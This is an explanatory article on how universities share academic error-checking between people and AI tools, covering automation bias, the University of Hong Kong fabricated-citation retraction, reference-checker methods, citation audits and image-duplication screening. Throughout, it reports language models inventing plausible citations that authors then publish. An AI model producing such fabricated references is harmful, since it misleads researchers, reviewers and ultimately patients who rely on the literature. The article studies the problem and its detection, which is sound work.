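# Human and AI Checking of Academic Work in Universities

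## How people and AI share the work of checking academic content

Academic checking is the search for errors and false statements in papers, theses and reports, before or after other people rely on them. It covers honest mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a mislabelled figure, as well as weak methods and fraud. For most of its history, people have done all of it by hand. Universities, journals and conferences now use AI systems to search for invented references, altered images, machine-written text and mistakes in mathematics or statistics, though a person usually makes the final decision.

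In a *combined check*, an AI system does part of the search for problems and a person makes the decisions. The AI produces *flags*, which are possible problems that a person has yet to judge. The person can uphold a false flag, dismiss a true one, or never open the paper that contains the error. How often each of these happens depends partly on how good the software is and partly on who checks what, and in which order.

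### Who checks, and when

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that every publication system assumes the author has checked the work and takes responsibility for it before reviewers check it again. The two researchers ran groups of AI agents that wrote research drafts faster than they could read them. They argue that the author's check is then missing, and that no amount of review replaces it.

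After the author come several other people, each with different material to hand.

| Who | When | What they can examine | Errors they are well placed to see | Errors they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and co-authors | Before submission | Raw data, code, notebooks, sources | Slips in calculation, wrong citations, mislabelled figures | Flaws in their own assumptions |
| Supervisor | During the work | Drafts, and the data on request | Weak design, missing literature, results that look too good | Single errors in code or references |
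| Peer reviewers and editors | After submission | The manuscript and its supplements | Faulty methods, conclusions that outrun the results | Made-up data, bugs in code they do not run |
| Thesis examiners | At the end of a degree | The thesis, and the candidate in person | Arguments the candidate cannot defend | Errors in the underlying records |
| University integrity office | After an allegation | Original data, correspondence, interviews | Fabrication, falsification, plagiarism | Anything nobody reports |
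| Readers | After publication | The paper, shared data, other papers | Results that fail to replicate, images reused across papers | Whatever the paper leaves out |

Authors know the most about how their work was produced, but they are also the least impartial about it. Peer reviewers are more impartial, but they see only the finished manuscript, where an invented dataset can look exactly like a real one. The integrity office is independent of the author and can demand the original records, though it generally acts only after a complaint.

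AI tools can be used at any of these points, and the harm from a mistake depends on which one. A false flag before submission wastes a few minutes of an author's time, while one in a misconduct case can lead to a student losing their degree.

### The sequential check

In a *sequential check*, the AI reads everything and a person looks only at what the AI has flagged, which saves labour.

Three measures describe how well such a check works. *Recall* is the share of errors that the check finds. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that mark real errors.

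In a hypothetical example, a university uses a tool to check 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain an error. The tool has 70% recall, so it flags 70 of the flawed papers. Its false alarm rate is 20%, so it also flags 180 of the 900 sound ones. Of these 250 flags, 28% are correct. A person then reviews all 250 and upholds 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the incorrect ones.

| | Papers with an error | Sound papers | Total |
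|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the AI | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Upheld by the person | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| Dismissed by the person | 14 | 162 | 176 |
| Never flagged, never read | 30 | 720 | 750 |

The person's review raises precision from 28% to 76%, with 56 real errors among the 74 upheld findings, and clears 162 sound papers that the AI had wrongly flagged. Recall falls from 70% to 56% because the person also dismisses 14 real errors. Nobody opens the 30 flawed papers that the AI passed, so the recall of the whole sequential check cannot exceed the AI's recall, however careful the person is.

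Precision also depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 papers contain an error, the same tool raises 7 true flags and 198 false ones, a precision of about 3%. After the same person reviews the flags, roughly 6 true findings and 20 false ones remain. Most of the upheld findings are then wrong, although neither the tool nor the person has got any worse. Precision measured on a test set full of bad papers is therefore a very poor guide to precision on ordinary submissions.

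### The parallel check

In a *parallel check*, a person and an AI examine the same work separately, and then somebody pools their findings. Suppose the AI finds 70 of 100 flawed papers, and a person who has not seen its report finds 30% of them. If the two miss flawed papers independently of each other, the person will find 9 of the 30 that the AI missed. Together they find 79 of the 100, so their combined recall is 1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.30) = 0.79.

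Those 79 are the flawed papers that the person or the tool has spotted, before anyone decides which findings to accept. If the person stands by the 30 errors found unaided and upholds 80% of the 49 that only the tool found, about 69 remain, compared with 56 in the sequential check. This approach requires a person to read all 1,000 papers, who will also report some false findings.

The assumption that the two checkers err independently is doubtful. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same items, so that the second adds little to the first. The benefit of adding a person depends on the person's recall on the papers that the tool got wrong. If those papers hold the subtle flaws and the person finds only 10% of them, the pair's total rises from 70 to 73. If the person finds nothing new, it stays at 70. Pairing one AI with another has the same problem. Gusev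 and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A person probably adds more to a tool than a second, similar tool would, at least until the person has read the tool's report.

### What reviewers find without AI

A human recall of 30% is close to the figure from the best-known experiment on the subject. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The trial used *planted errors*, which researchers insert into a paper to count how many a checker detects.

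Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) built the test in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* from three published papers, each on a randomised trial of ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. Reviewers received the papers one at a time over several months, with the journal's standard guidance and a request to reply within three weeks. They knew the papers were part of a study.

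On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but on every paper fewer than 40% of the other reviewers did.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors for a while. One group attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-taught package, and a third got no training. On the next paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months later, Schroter and colleagues found no significant difference after adjusting for reviewers' initial performance. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review from Cochrane,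 an organisation that pools medical evidence, reports 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, and rates the evidence as low-certainty. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers, which appears to be the same BMJ trial, so they should not count as a second confirmation.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, which would understate their ability. Others found the original article, realised that somebody had altered it, and searched harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat better group. But the low detection rate does not seem to be limited to one journal. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two other planted-error trials. In one, 221 reviewers found an average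 of two of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the other, 203 participants found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% missed a mismatch between the paper's conclusions and its results.

The BMJ trial has two limitations as a benchmark for AI. Every test paper was flawed, so the trial can't provide a false alarm rate. It also counts errors within a paper, while the invented case above counts flawed papers. A reviewer who finds three of a paper's nine errors has still identified it as flawed. But if a paper has only one serious error, a recall of 30% means a given reviewer will probably miss it. Two reviewers who err independently would catch it about half the time, and three would catch it about two-thirds of the time. An AI system that found 40% of such errors would seem poor in isolation but would still do better than the average reviewer in the trial.

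### Automation bias

These figures describe people working alone, and the same people may search differently when given a machine's report. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how AI systems use security software, draws on research on people to distinguish two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

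Upholding a false flag because the AI raised it is an error of commission. Errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it, are harder to see. A sequential check allows these errors by design, since nobody reads the 750 papers without a flag. They can also happen in a parallel check if the person sees a clean AI report first and skims the paper because of it.

Whether people correct an AI's mistakes seems to depend a good deal on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. This matters for academic checking because some flags take much more work to test than others. Anyone can test a claim that a cited article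 does not exist in a minute or two, but testing a claim that a proof breaks down at its third step may mean redoing most of the refereeing.

It is less clear whether expertise protects against automation bias. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) relies on a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had specialists doing tasks from their own field, while five of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work. An academic who reads one paper in their own specialism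 is probably less prone to the bias than the laboratory figures suggest, but may behave more like the online workers when they have 250 flags to clear before a deadline.

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants first made an identification themselves and then saw an AI's suggestion. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In the invented case, the person dismissed 14 true flags. Low precision makes this problem worse, because false alarms are a common reason why people stop using an aid. With 180 false flags to 70 true ones, a person who still upholds 80% of the true ones is doing rather well.

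When software explains its advice, people can become more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Over-reliance also falls when people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A parallel check meets this condition if the person records their own findings before seeing the AI's.

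### Responsibility, and how to tell whether oversight works

Most research guidance addresses the risk of AI error by holding a person responsible for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, for example, both bar AI tools from authorship. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (third version, 2026) begin their recommendations to researchers with "remain ultimately responsible for scientific output". The Commission expects researchers to check every reference, the content of the works they cite and any AI summary of those works, since a model may invent a citation or misdescribe a real one. Researchers may use AI to screen for bad practice such as plagiarism if they disclose its use and keep it under human supervision.

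The European Commission is stricter about peer review, advising researchers to refrain from any substantial use of generative AI. Under its non-binding guidelines, reviewers can use AI to look up background but should not have it assess the work or draft the report. This advice may change. New working groups are considering updates on AI in peer review and in the evaluation of proposals, according to *EU COM group on generative AI use in science*, a notice from STM, the trade association of scientific publishers.

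The rule establishes who is responsible for an error, but the guidelines include no test of whether that person will find it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that human oversight is one more stage of verification, "whose reliability must itself be established". They object in particular to records that show only whether a person accepted or rejected something, because these don't distinguish careful approval from approval without checking.

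The invented case supports them. The log of the sequential check would contain 250 flags and 74 upheld findings. If the careful person were replaced by someone who upheld 74 flags at random, about 21 of those findings would be real errors and 53 would be wrong, compared with 56 and 18 for the careful person. The log would still contain the same totals, with a responsible person's name beside every decision.

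Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For a person whose job is to detect an AI's errors, they name three conditions: the errors must be detectable, the person must be able to recognise them, and the available interventions must work. An arrangement that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. In academic checking, the first condition often fails unnoticed. For example, a reviewer who receives an AI's verdict on a dataset, but not the dataset itself, has no way to test the verdict before signing it.

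Most logs leave out the information needed to measure the person's contribution. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a method for pathologists who use AI, which is to record their judgement before and after the advice and count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. This captures only errors of commission. Finding errors that nobody flagged requires rechecking papers that passed. For AI reviewers, Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest random sampling, which factories use for goods they cannot inspect one by one. Experts would check a sample of what the reviewers accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the exercise whenever the models change. The same method would work for a combined check. In the invented case, about four of a random 100 from the 750 unflagged papers would contain an error.

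An expert with the recall of a BMJ reviewer would find roughly one of the four, so the university would conclude that its check was far better than it is. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever inserted them knows how many there are, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors researchers actually make.

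## Invented references at the University of Hong Kong and the tools that look for them

A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist. Few errors in academic writing are easier to confirm, because anyone can search for the cited title. Language models produce such references by accident, often with a plausible title, a real researcher's name and tidy formatting. In October 2025 a journal published an article with at least 20 fabricated references, although it had six authors and had gone through two rounds of peer review.

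### The Hong Kong case

In *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong*, Bai et al. (2025) used census data to divide the fall in the city's fertility rate since 1981 into three parts: fewer marriages, fewer births within marriage, and fewer births outside it. They attributed 69% of the fall to the decline in marriage. The article appeared in *China Population and Development Studies*, a Springer Nature journal. Yiming Bai, the first author, was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). Paul Yip, a professor of population health and an associate dean there, was the corresponding author and was responsible for oversight. TVB News' *Suspected use of AI for HKU doctoral thesis* (2025) called the work a thesis, but it was a journal article, so it did not go to thesis examiners.

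In early November a social media user wrote that, according to a friend, many of the references looked like AI inventions. Reporters then checked the list. *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star, reports that at least 20 of the 61 entries appeared not to exist. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that up to 24 could not be verified. The first entry, an article on women's changing role in the family, did not turn up on Google Scholar. Some entries had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, but it led nowhere. One entry named Yip himself as co-author of a 2017 paper on delayed marriage, which was missing from the journal issue cited.

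Yip apologised on 9 November. He said that Bai had used AI to help with the references without checking the result, and that she told him this only after the allegations appeared online. He denied that this breached academic integrity, saying the content was genuine and had passed two rounds of review.

The journal's initial response was much the same. In a notice on 10 November, it attributed "some mismatches and inaccuracies" to the authors' oversight and stated that the conclusions, data and theoretical framework were unaffected. Four days later, Springer Nature added an editor's note announcing an investigation, as The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reported. The journal retracted the article on 15 December. Ngo (2025) reports in *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* that the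 journal acknowledged in the retraction note that its editorial office had overlooked verifying the references.

HKU announced its findings on 17 December. In a statement quoted in RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025), the university confirmed that the article cited non-existent publications generated by AI and that the student had not disclosed this. Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of his faculty and the university. Bai faced disciplinary proceedings. HKU also promised compulsory training and assessment for all its researchers on topics including the use of AI.

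The journal's first defence has some merit, because the calculation rests on government statistics and deleting the whole reference list would not change it. But the article also relies on the literature for claims about behaviour. For example, Bai et al. cite the missing 2017 paper, with one other, to support a link between later first births and a lower chance of a second child.

The article's data were also inconsistent. One table gives Hong Kong's fertility rate for 2016 as 0.88 births per woman, while two others give 1.205. For 1996 the figures are 0.93 and 1.191. A reader can find these discrepancies by comparing the tables, without AI or a database. The journal vouched for the data the day after Yip's apology, apparently without noticing them.

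### Who could have caught it

Bai was in the best position to check the references. She could have looked up each title as the tool produced it, and at a minute or two each, all 61 would have taken between one and two hours.

Yip would not have needed to look anything up to check the paper with his own name on it. A professor with a long publication record may not remember every article, and this one didn't look out of place directly above another entry from the same year by a different Chen and Yip. Still, anybody reading the list with moderate care might have questioned it. Yip said the other four authors gave advice and helped with the data analysis, and presumably none of them thought of the references as their job.

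The peer reviewers had two opportunities to catch the invented references, but journals rarely expect reviewers to look up every citation. Reviewers in the BMJ trial missed most major errors even in the parts of a paper that reviewers do read closely. Springer Nature also bars reviewers from uploading manuscripts to generative AI tools, over accuracy and confidentiality concerns, which rules out one quick way to check references.

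The reviewers may not have seen the final reference list. The journal accepted the article on 11 September 2025, but eight of the published references give a retrieval date of 20 September, so somebody was still editing the list after peer review had ended. These eight are mostly government documents, and nothing shows that the fabricated entries were added at the same time, but a check at acceptance would not have covered the list as published.

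The only remaining check was the editorial office, which admitted that it did not verify the references. Yip sat on the journal's editorial board, which may have made the staff more trusting, though no evidence has emerged that this affected the review.

Robert Davison, who edits the *Information Systems Journal*, told the South China Morning Post that he does not check every reference. He knows many of the authors in his field and can quickly spot fakes, including some attributed to him. This probably works well for an experienced editor in a small field, but it is risky to rely on because fake references tend to carry familiar names. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that when a fabricated reference names a real researcher, that person has on average 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

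Springer Nature requires authors to declare any use of AI beyond basic copy editing, but this rule did not help because the article had no declaration. Such a rule depends on the same people who failed to check the references. The university started looking only after the story was public.

### Retractions in Korea and elsewhere

A year later, in November 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* described similar cases at Korean institutions. Researchers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information withdrew their own paper shortly after publication because AI had made up eleven of its references. In a government-funded study of China's space industry, 17 of about 40 references contained errors. The journal retracted the study, and the researcher received a three-year ban from publishing in journals, a much heavier penalty than any announced in Hong Kong.

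*Scientific Reports* and *Heliyon* retracted two other Korean papers over references that were irrelevant or wrongly cited, rather than nonexistent. The newspaper also reports totals from Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks retractions. Since 2023, journals have retracted 205 papers by researchers at Korean institutions over AI-generated material and another 316 over citation or sourcing problems. The second figure covers citation problems of every kind, so it does not show how many references were fabricated.

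All these Korean cases came to light after publication, as in Hong Kong. Senior people and well-known journals have had the same problem. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the editors of a higher education journal wrote an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had the works they wanted to cite listed by their numbers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn these numbers into formatted references, but most of the resulting entries could not be found in public databases.

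Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, described a similar experience in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools invent references, checked every citation, but he still missed a fake one. It passed several layers of peer review before an editor questioned it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

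Formatting and polishing usually come late, when authors believe the checking is over. To catch errors introduced at this stage, someone has to check the reference list as the journal will print it.

### How a reference checker works

Automated checkers compare each reference with large catalogues of published work. Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Cornell University, describe theirs in enough detail to follow:

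1. The software extracts every reference from a paper and splits it into parts, such as the title and the authors.
2. It searches for the title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two catalogues of academic literature.
3. It scores how closely the text of the cited title resembles the titles it retrieves. If one is close enough, the reference counts as real. This step matched 95.1% of references.
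4. A language model goes through the rest and removes anything that is unlikely to be an academic work, which reduces the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. The software then extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search. That leaves 1.54%.
5. The software looks up what remains on Google Scholar, which covers more sources.

More than two-thirds of the references that failed the first search were therefore newspaper articles, web pages and similar sources, or titles that the software had misread, rather than missing academic works.

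Topaz's team started from the identifier instead. For an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, their system retrieved the PubMed record for each reference that had a PubMed number and compared it with the citation in the paper. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that a title absent from all four counted as fabricated, while one that existed under a different number counted as an ordinary reference error.

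GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, uses a broader test than Zhao and colleagues, who look only at the title. Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) reports that the company's tool searches the web and academic databases for the authors, title, venue and link, and flags a reference even when it partly matches a real paper. If a language model adds five nonexistent authors to a real article, the tool can catch the reference, while Zhao and colleagues would pass it.

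Software can also judge a reference by its wording, without looking anything up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers 69,557 citations produced by ten language models. A classifier that saw only the text of each reference had an AUC of 0.876, meaning that, given one fabricated and one real reference, it would rank the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. The AUC fell to 0.834 for language models it had not encountered in training. Its best clue was that fabricated references list fewer authors. Such a classifier may help a checker decide which references to look up first, but it is far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

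More promisingly, the same study found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models produced the same citation. Language models evidently tend to invent different citations, so their errors overlap much less here than those of the AI judges in the panel that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them when a system checks more than 100 million references. False alarms occur when authors make typing errors or shorten titles, or when software misreads the layout of a page. Many real works are also missing from the big catalogues, including articles in some non-English journals and in small specialist ones. The Hong Kong article cited many local government documents, which may partly explain why the newspapers' counts of its missing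 references ranged from 20 to 24.

The Lancet audit's system had a precision of 91%, which suggests that roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it labelled as fabricated are real works. In the same team's later study of science and engineering papers, two independent experts checked a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. GPTZero claims its tool is more than 99% accurate, but the company benefits from reporting a high figure, and "accuracy" could mean several things.

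Even if a tool flags 99% of fabricated references and only 1% of real ones, a person still has to check its flags. Suppose a university checks 1,000 papers with 50 references each, and 0.27% of the references are fabricated, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for biomedical papers in August 2025. Of the 50,000 references, 135 are fabricated, and the tool flags 134 of them. It also flags 499 real ones, so only about a fifth of its flags are correct.

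But a person can test each of these flags in about two minutes. Testing all 633 would take around 21 hours, compared with more than 1,600 hours to look up every reference by hand. A sequential check like this works much better for references than for most kinds of error, because a person can settle nearly every flag quickly without relying on the tool. GPTZero had an employee verify each flagged citation in its analysis of conference papers.

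### What a lookup cannot see

The Korean study of the space industry also cited a Chinese government policy document on eye health. If the document is real, a checker will pass it, since a lookup shows only that a source exists. A person usually has to read the source to tell whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider misused real citations the more common problem, and reliable methods for detecting them are still being developed. Errors in references were common long before language models. Topaz's team notes that about one in four references in medical journals contains some kind of error.

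This limits what a clean report from a checker can show. If Bai had run a checker and replaced the 20 or so missing works with real ones on roughly the right subject, the reference list would have passed. But the article would have been no better supported unless somebody had also read the replacements.

Fabricated references can also end up in databases. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication, and they warn that the build-up could make fabricated references harder to detect. Their own method is somewhat vulnerable to this problem, because its last step accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows the same title cited consistently across several papers. A fake reference that enough authors have copied would therefore count as real.

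### How many there are

The main audits count different things over different periods.

| Audit | References and papers examined | Fabricated references | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, in *The Lancet* | 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 | 2,810 |
| Columbia, in PNAS | 21.6 million references in 500,000 science, engineering and computing papers, January 2023 to March 2026 | 1,135 | 619 |
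| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints, January 2020 to August 2025 | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone | No single total |
| GPTZero | 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference | At least 100 | 51 |

In early 2026 the Lancet audit found 56.9 fabricated references for every 10,000 papers, up from about 4 in 2023. Since some papers had several, only one paper in 277 was affected, or about 36 in 10,000, up from about 3.5 in 2023. News reports of a twelvefold rise and of a tenfold rise can therefore both be right, because the twelvefold figure is for references and the tenfold figure is for papers.

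Topaz's team checked references with a DOI in five fields for the PNAS study, which appeared in late October or early November 2026. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), Business News This Week's reprint of Columbia's press release, puts the share of papers with fabricated references at one in 1,600 in 2023 and one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Physics had the highest rate, at 25.6 per 10,000 papers, and chemistry the lowest, at 4.3. The team estimates that about 8,500 papers in these fields contain at least one fabricated reference.

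The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that GPTZero used its analysis to promote its citation checker. Goldman gives the number of papers with fake citations as at least 53, not 51, but both are about 1% of the papers examined. At least three reviewers had reviewed each paper, and NeurIPS had told its reviewers that year to flag invented references. One paper credited a cited work to "John Doe and Jane Smith". Questioning those names takes no expertise, so the reviewers probably never read the reference list.

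The figures in the first and third rows differ most. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for August 2025. The Lancet audit used the open-access part of the same archive and found half as many in more than three years. Relative to the number of papers, Zhao and colleagues' figure is more than twenty times higher.

Much of it probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) notes that the audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An invented work has no PubMed record, so any number given for it must belong to another work or to none. Most fabricated references may well be among the roughly 28 million that the audit never examined, so its total is best read as a minimum.

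The Cornell-led figure could instead be too high, because Zhao and colleagues infer the number of fakes from a rise in unmatched references rather than identifying each one. They treat the share of unmatched references before late 2022 as the normal level of typing errors and unindexed sources, and attribute the increase since then to AI. Any growth in citations of real material that catalogues lack would therefore inflate the estimate. For the annual total, they also assume that the trend up to August continued until December. They consider the estimate conservative because their matching is lenient and does not count fakes that have a real title.

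All these audits are better evidence of an increase in fabricated references than of its cause. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) stresses that the PNAS figures cannot show that every missing work came from a chatbot. Topaz also mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, though these may use language models too. But the timing and distribution point to AI. The steepest rise begins in mid-2024, when papers written with language models would have started to appear in large numbers, and fields with more signs of AI writing have more fabricated references.

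In the Lancet audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, far fewer than the Hong Kong article. If a list of 50 references contains one fake, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. In the PNAS study, however, 27 papers contained more than a third of all the fabricated references.

### From one paper to the next

Authors often copy citations from other papers, commonly review articles, without opening the originals. In the Lancet audit, reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 for other types of article. Topaz says this is because reviews have longer reference lists and their authors are particularly likely to use AI to gather and summarise literature. Since the rate is per paper, the longer lists alone might explain much of the gap.

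Invented references can affect patients through systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question, and then through the clinical guidelines that rely on those reviews. A panel writing a guideline may see only that several papers support a treatment. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, other papers already cite some of the affected work, and it appears in systematic reviews that inform care. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references examined were fabricated.

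Fabricated references could plausibly endanger patients, but no one has measured how much harm they have done. A fabricated reference could mislead readers about a treatment if it supports an invented success rate, but not if it supports a true and well-established statement. Topaz's team plans to have experts grade how much several hundred fabricated references affect the papers that cite them.

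Publishers have corrected very little. At the time of the Lancet audit, they had acted on about 45 of the affected papers, or 1.6%. Journals had retracted two of the 619 papers in the PNAS study. Even a retraction does not reach everyone who has already copied the citation. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* went further than most and wrote to the six scholars whom a retracted article had falsely cited, as Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports. This at least tells the supposed authors that the works are in circulation.

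Checks before publication also remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references from bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, to their published versions in journals, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The July 2026 paper from Topaz's team found a larger difference, with 37.2 fabricated references per 10,000 medical preprints and 16.4 per 10,000 peer-reviewed articles, but it compared different papers, and the worst preprints may never be published in a journal. The bioRxiv figure is therefore the better measure of what editors and reviewers remove.

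### Penalties, and who ends up checking

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked output from a language model, including invented references. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes the rule as part of a patchy response. NeurIPS and ICLR, another large AI conference, treat fabricated references as grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper.

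In principle, penalties like these return the work of checking references to authors, who can do it with the least effort and can also tell whether a source supports their claim. Whether this happens depends largely on the chance of getting caught. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected many of the other papers for different faults. The data end in August 2025 and do not show whether the ban works. But with so few fabricated references caught, careless authors have little reason to fear a ban, and the occasional ban will fall on whoever happens to attract attention.

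Academics whose papers contain invented references will often be junior. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had fabricated references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than authors with comparable papers. Fabricated references were also more common in papers by one person or a small team. HKU's decision to take posts away from the professor as well as discipline the student may have been more useful than disciplining the student alone, because it gives senior academics a reason to read the reference lists in papers that carry their names.

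Opinions differ on how severe the penalties should be. Davison immediately rejects a paper if he finds a fake reference, and in serious cases he informs the authors' institution. The NeurIPS board, responding to GPTZero's findings, pointed out that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since the authors may only have asked a language model to format an incomplete citation. Topaz thinks editors should treat a paper with one unverifiable reference differently from a paper with five or more. This seems sensible, given that his own fake citation came from a commentary he had checked. Looking up the references in the final version would probably have helped him, but a harsher penalty would not have.

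His team wants publishers to run such a check on every submission before peer review, and some already do something similar. GPTZero says ICLR has hired it to check submissions. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that the journals use automated tools and had not found a fabricated reference in any paper they had published, 李 and 梅 report. Nobody seems to have tested this claim with planted errors.

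HKU chose to rely on training. In the BMJ trial, the benefit of training reviewers had largely disappeared after six months, but those reviewers were learning to find flaws in methods, which is much harder than looking up a title. Bai could have looked up the titles without taking a course, and the measures HKU announced still depend on each researcher remembering to do so.

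## Image screening before submission at American universities

A duplicated image is harder to notice than an invented reference, which a checker can expose by looking it up. Figures in biology and medicine often consist of many *panels*, such as microscope photographs or Western blots, which show the amount of a protein in a sample as dark bands. These images are data, so if the same photograph appears under the labels of two different experiments, at least one label is wrong, and the finding may be too.

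Several American universities now pay for software that checks papers for image duplication before they go to a journal. Ohio State gives all faculty, staff and students free use of Proofig, a commercial image checker (Ohio State, *Proofig AI*). Bowling Green State University also provides Proofig (Bowling Green State University, *Proofig AI*), and Northwestern's Galter Library announces it for medical school researchers in *Enhancing Workflows for Research Integrity*. The University of Rochester gives researchers accounts for a rival product, Imagetwin, and checks images in Proofig for those who email its research office (University of Rochester, *ImageTwin*).

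The software compares each panel with the rest of the manuscript and with millions of published images, and returns a list of flags. The authors then decide which flags mark real problems and correct the figures.

### How the software finds a duplicate

The companies publish little about their methods. Imagetwin's developers say that it generates "something like a fingerprint" for each image, according to The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024). Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha (2024), in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, describe a method of their own in full. They designed it to trace images that different papers share:

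1. The software extracts the figures from each PDF and cuts them into panels.
2. A neural network turns each panel into a list of numbers that changes little if someone crops, resizes, mirrors or recolours the image. Using these lists, the software picks the 400 most similar panels of the same type from other papers.
3. In each pair of panels, it marks distinctive points and describes the area around each one in a way that survives changes of scale, rotation and colour. It then matches the points that look most alike.
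4. Some of these matches are coincidences, so the software searches for a single shift, rotation and change of size that would carry as many points as possible from one panel onto their partners in the other. It tries a mirrored copy as well. If fewer than 20 points fit, it drops the pair.
5. It draws an outline around the matched points and calculates how much of each panel the outline covers. At 1% or more of either panel, the pair counts as suspicious.

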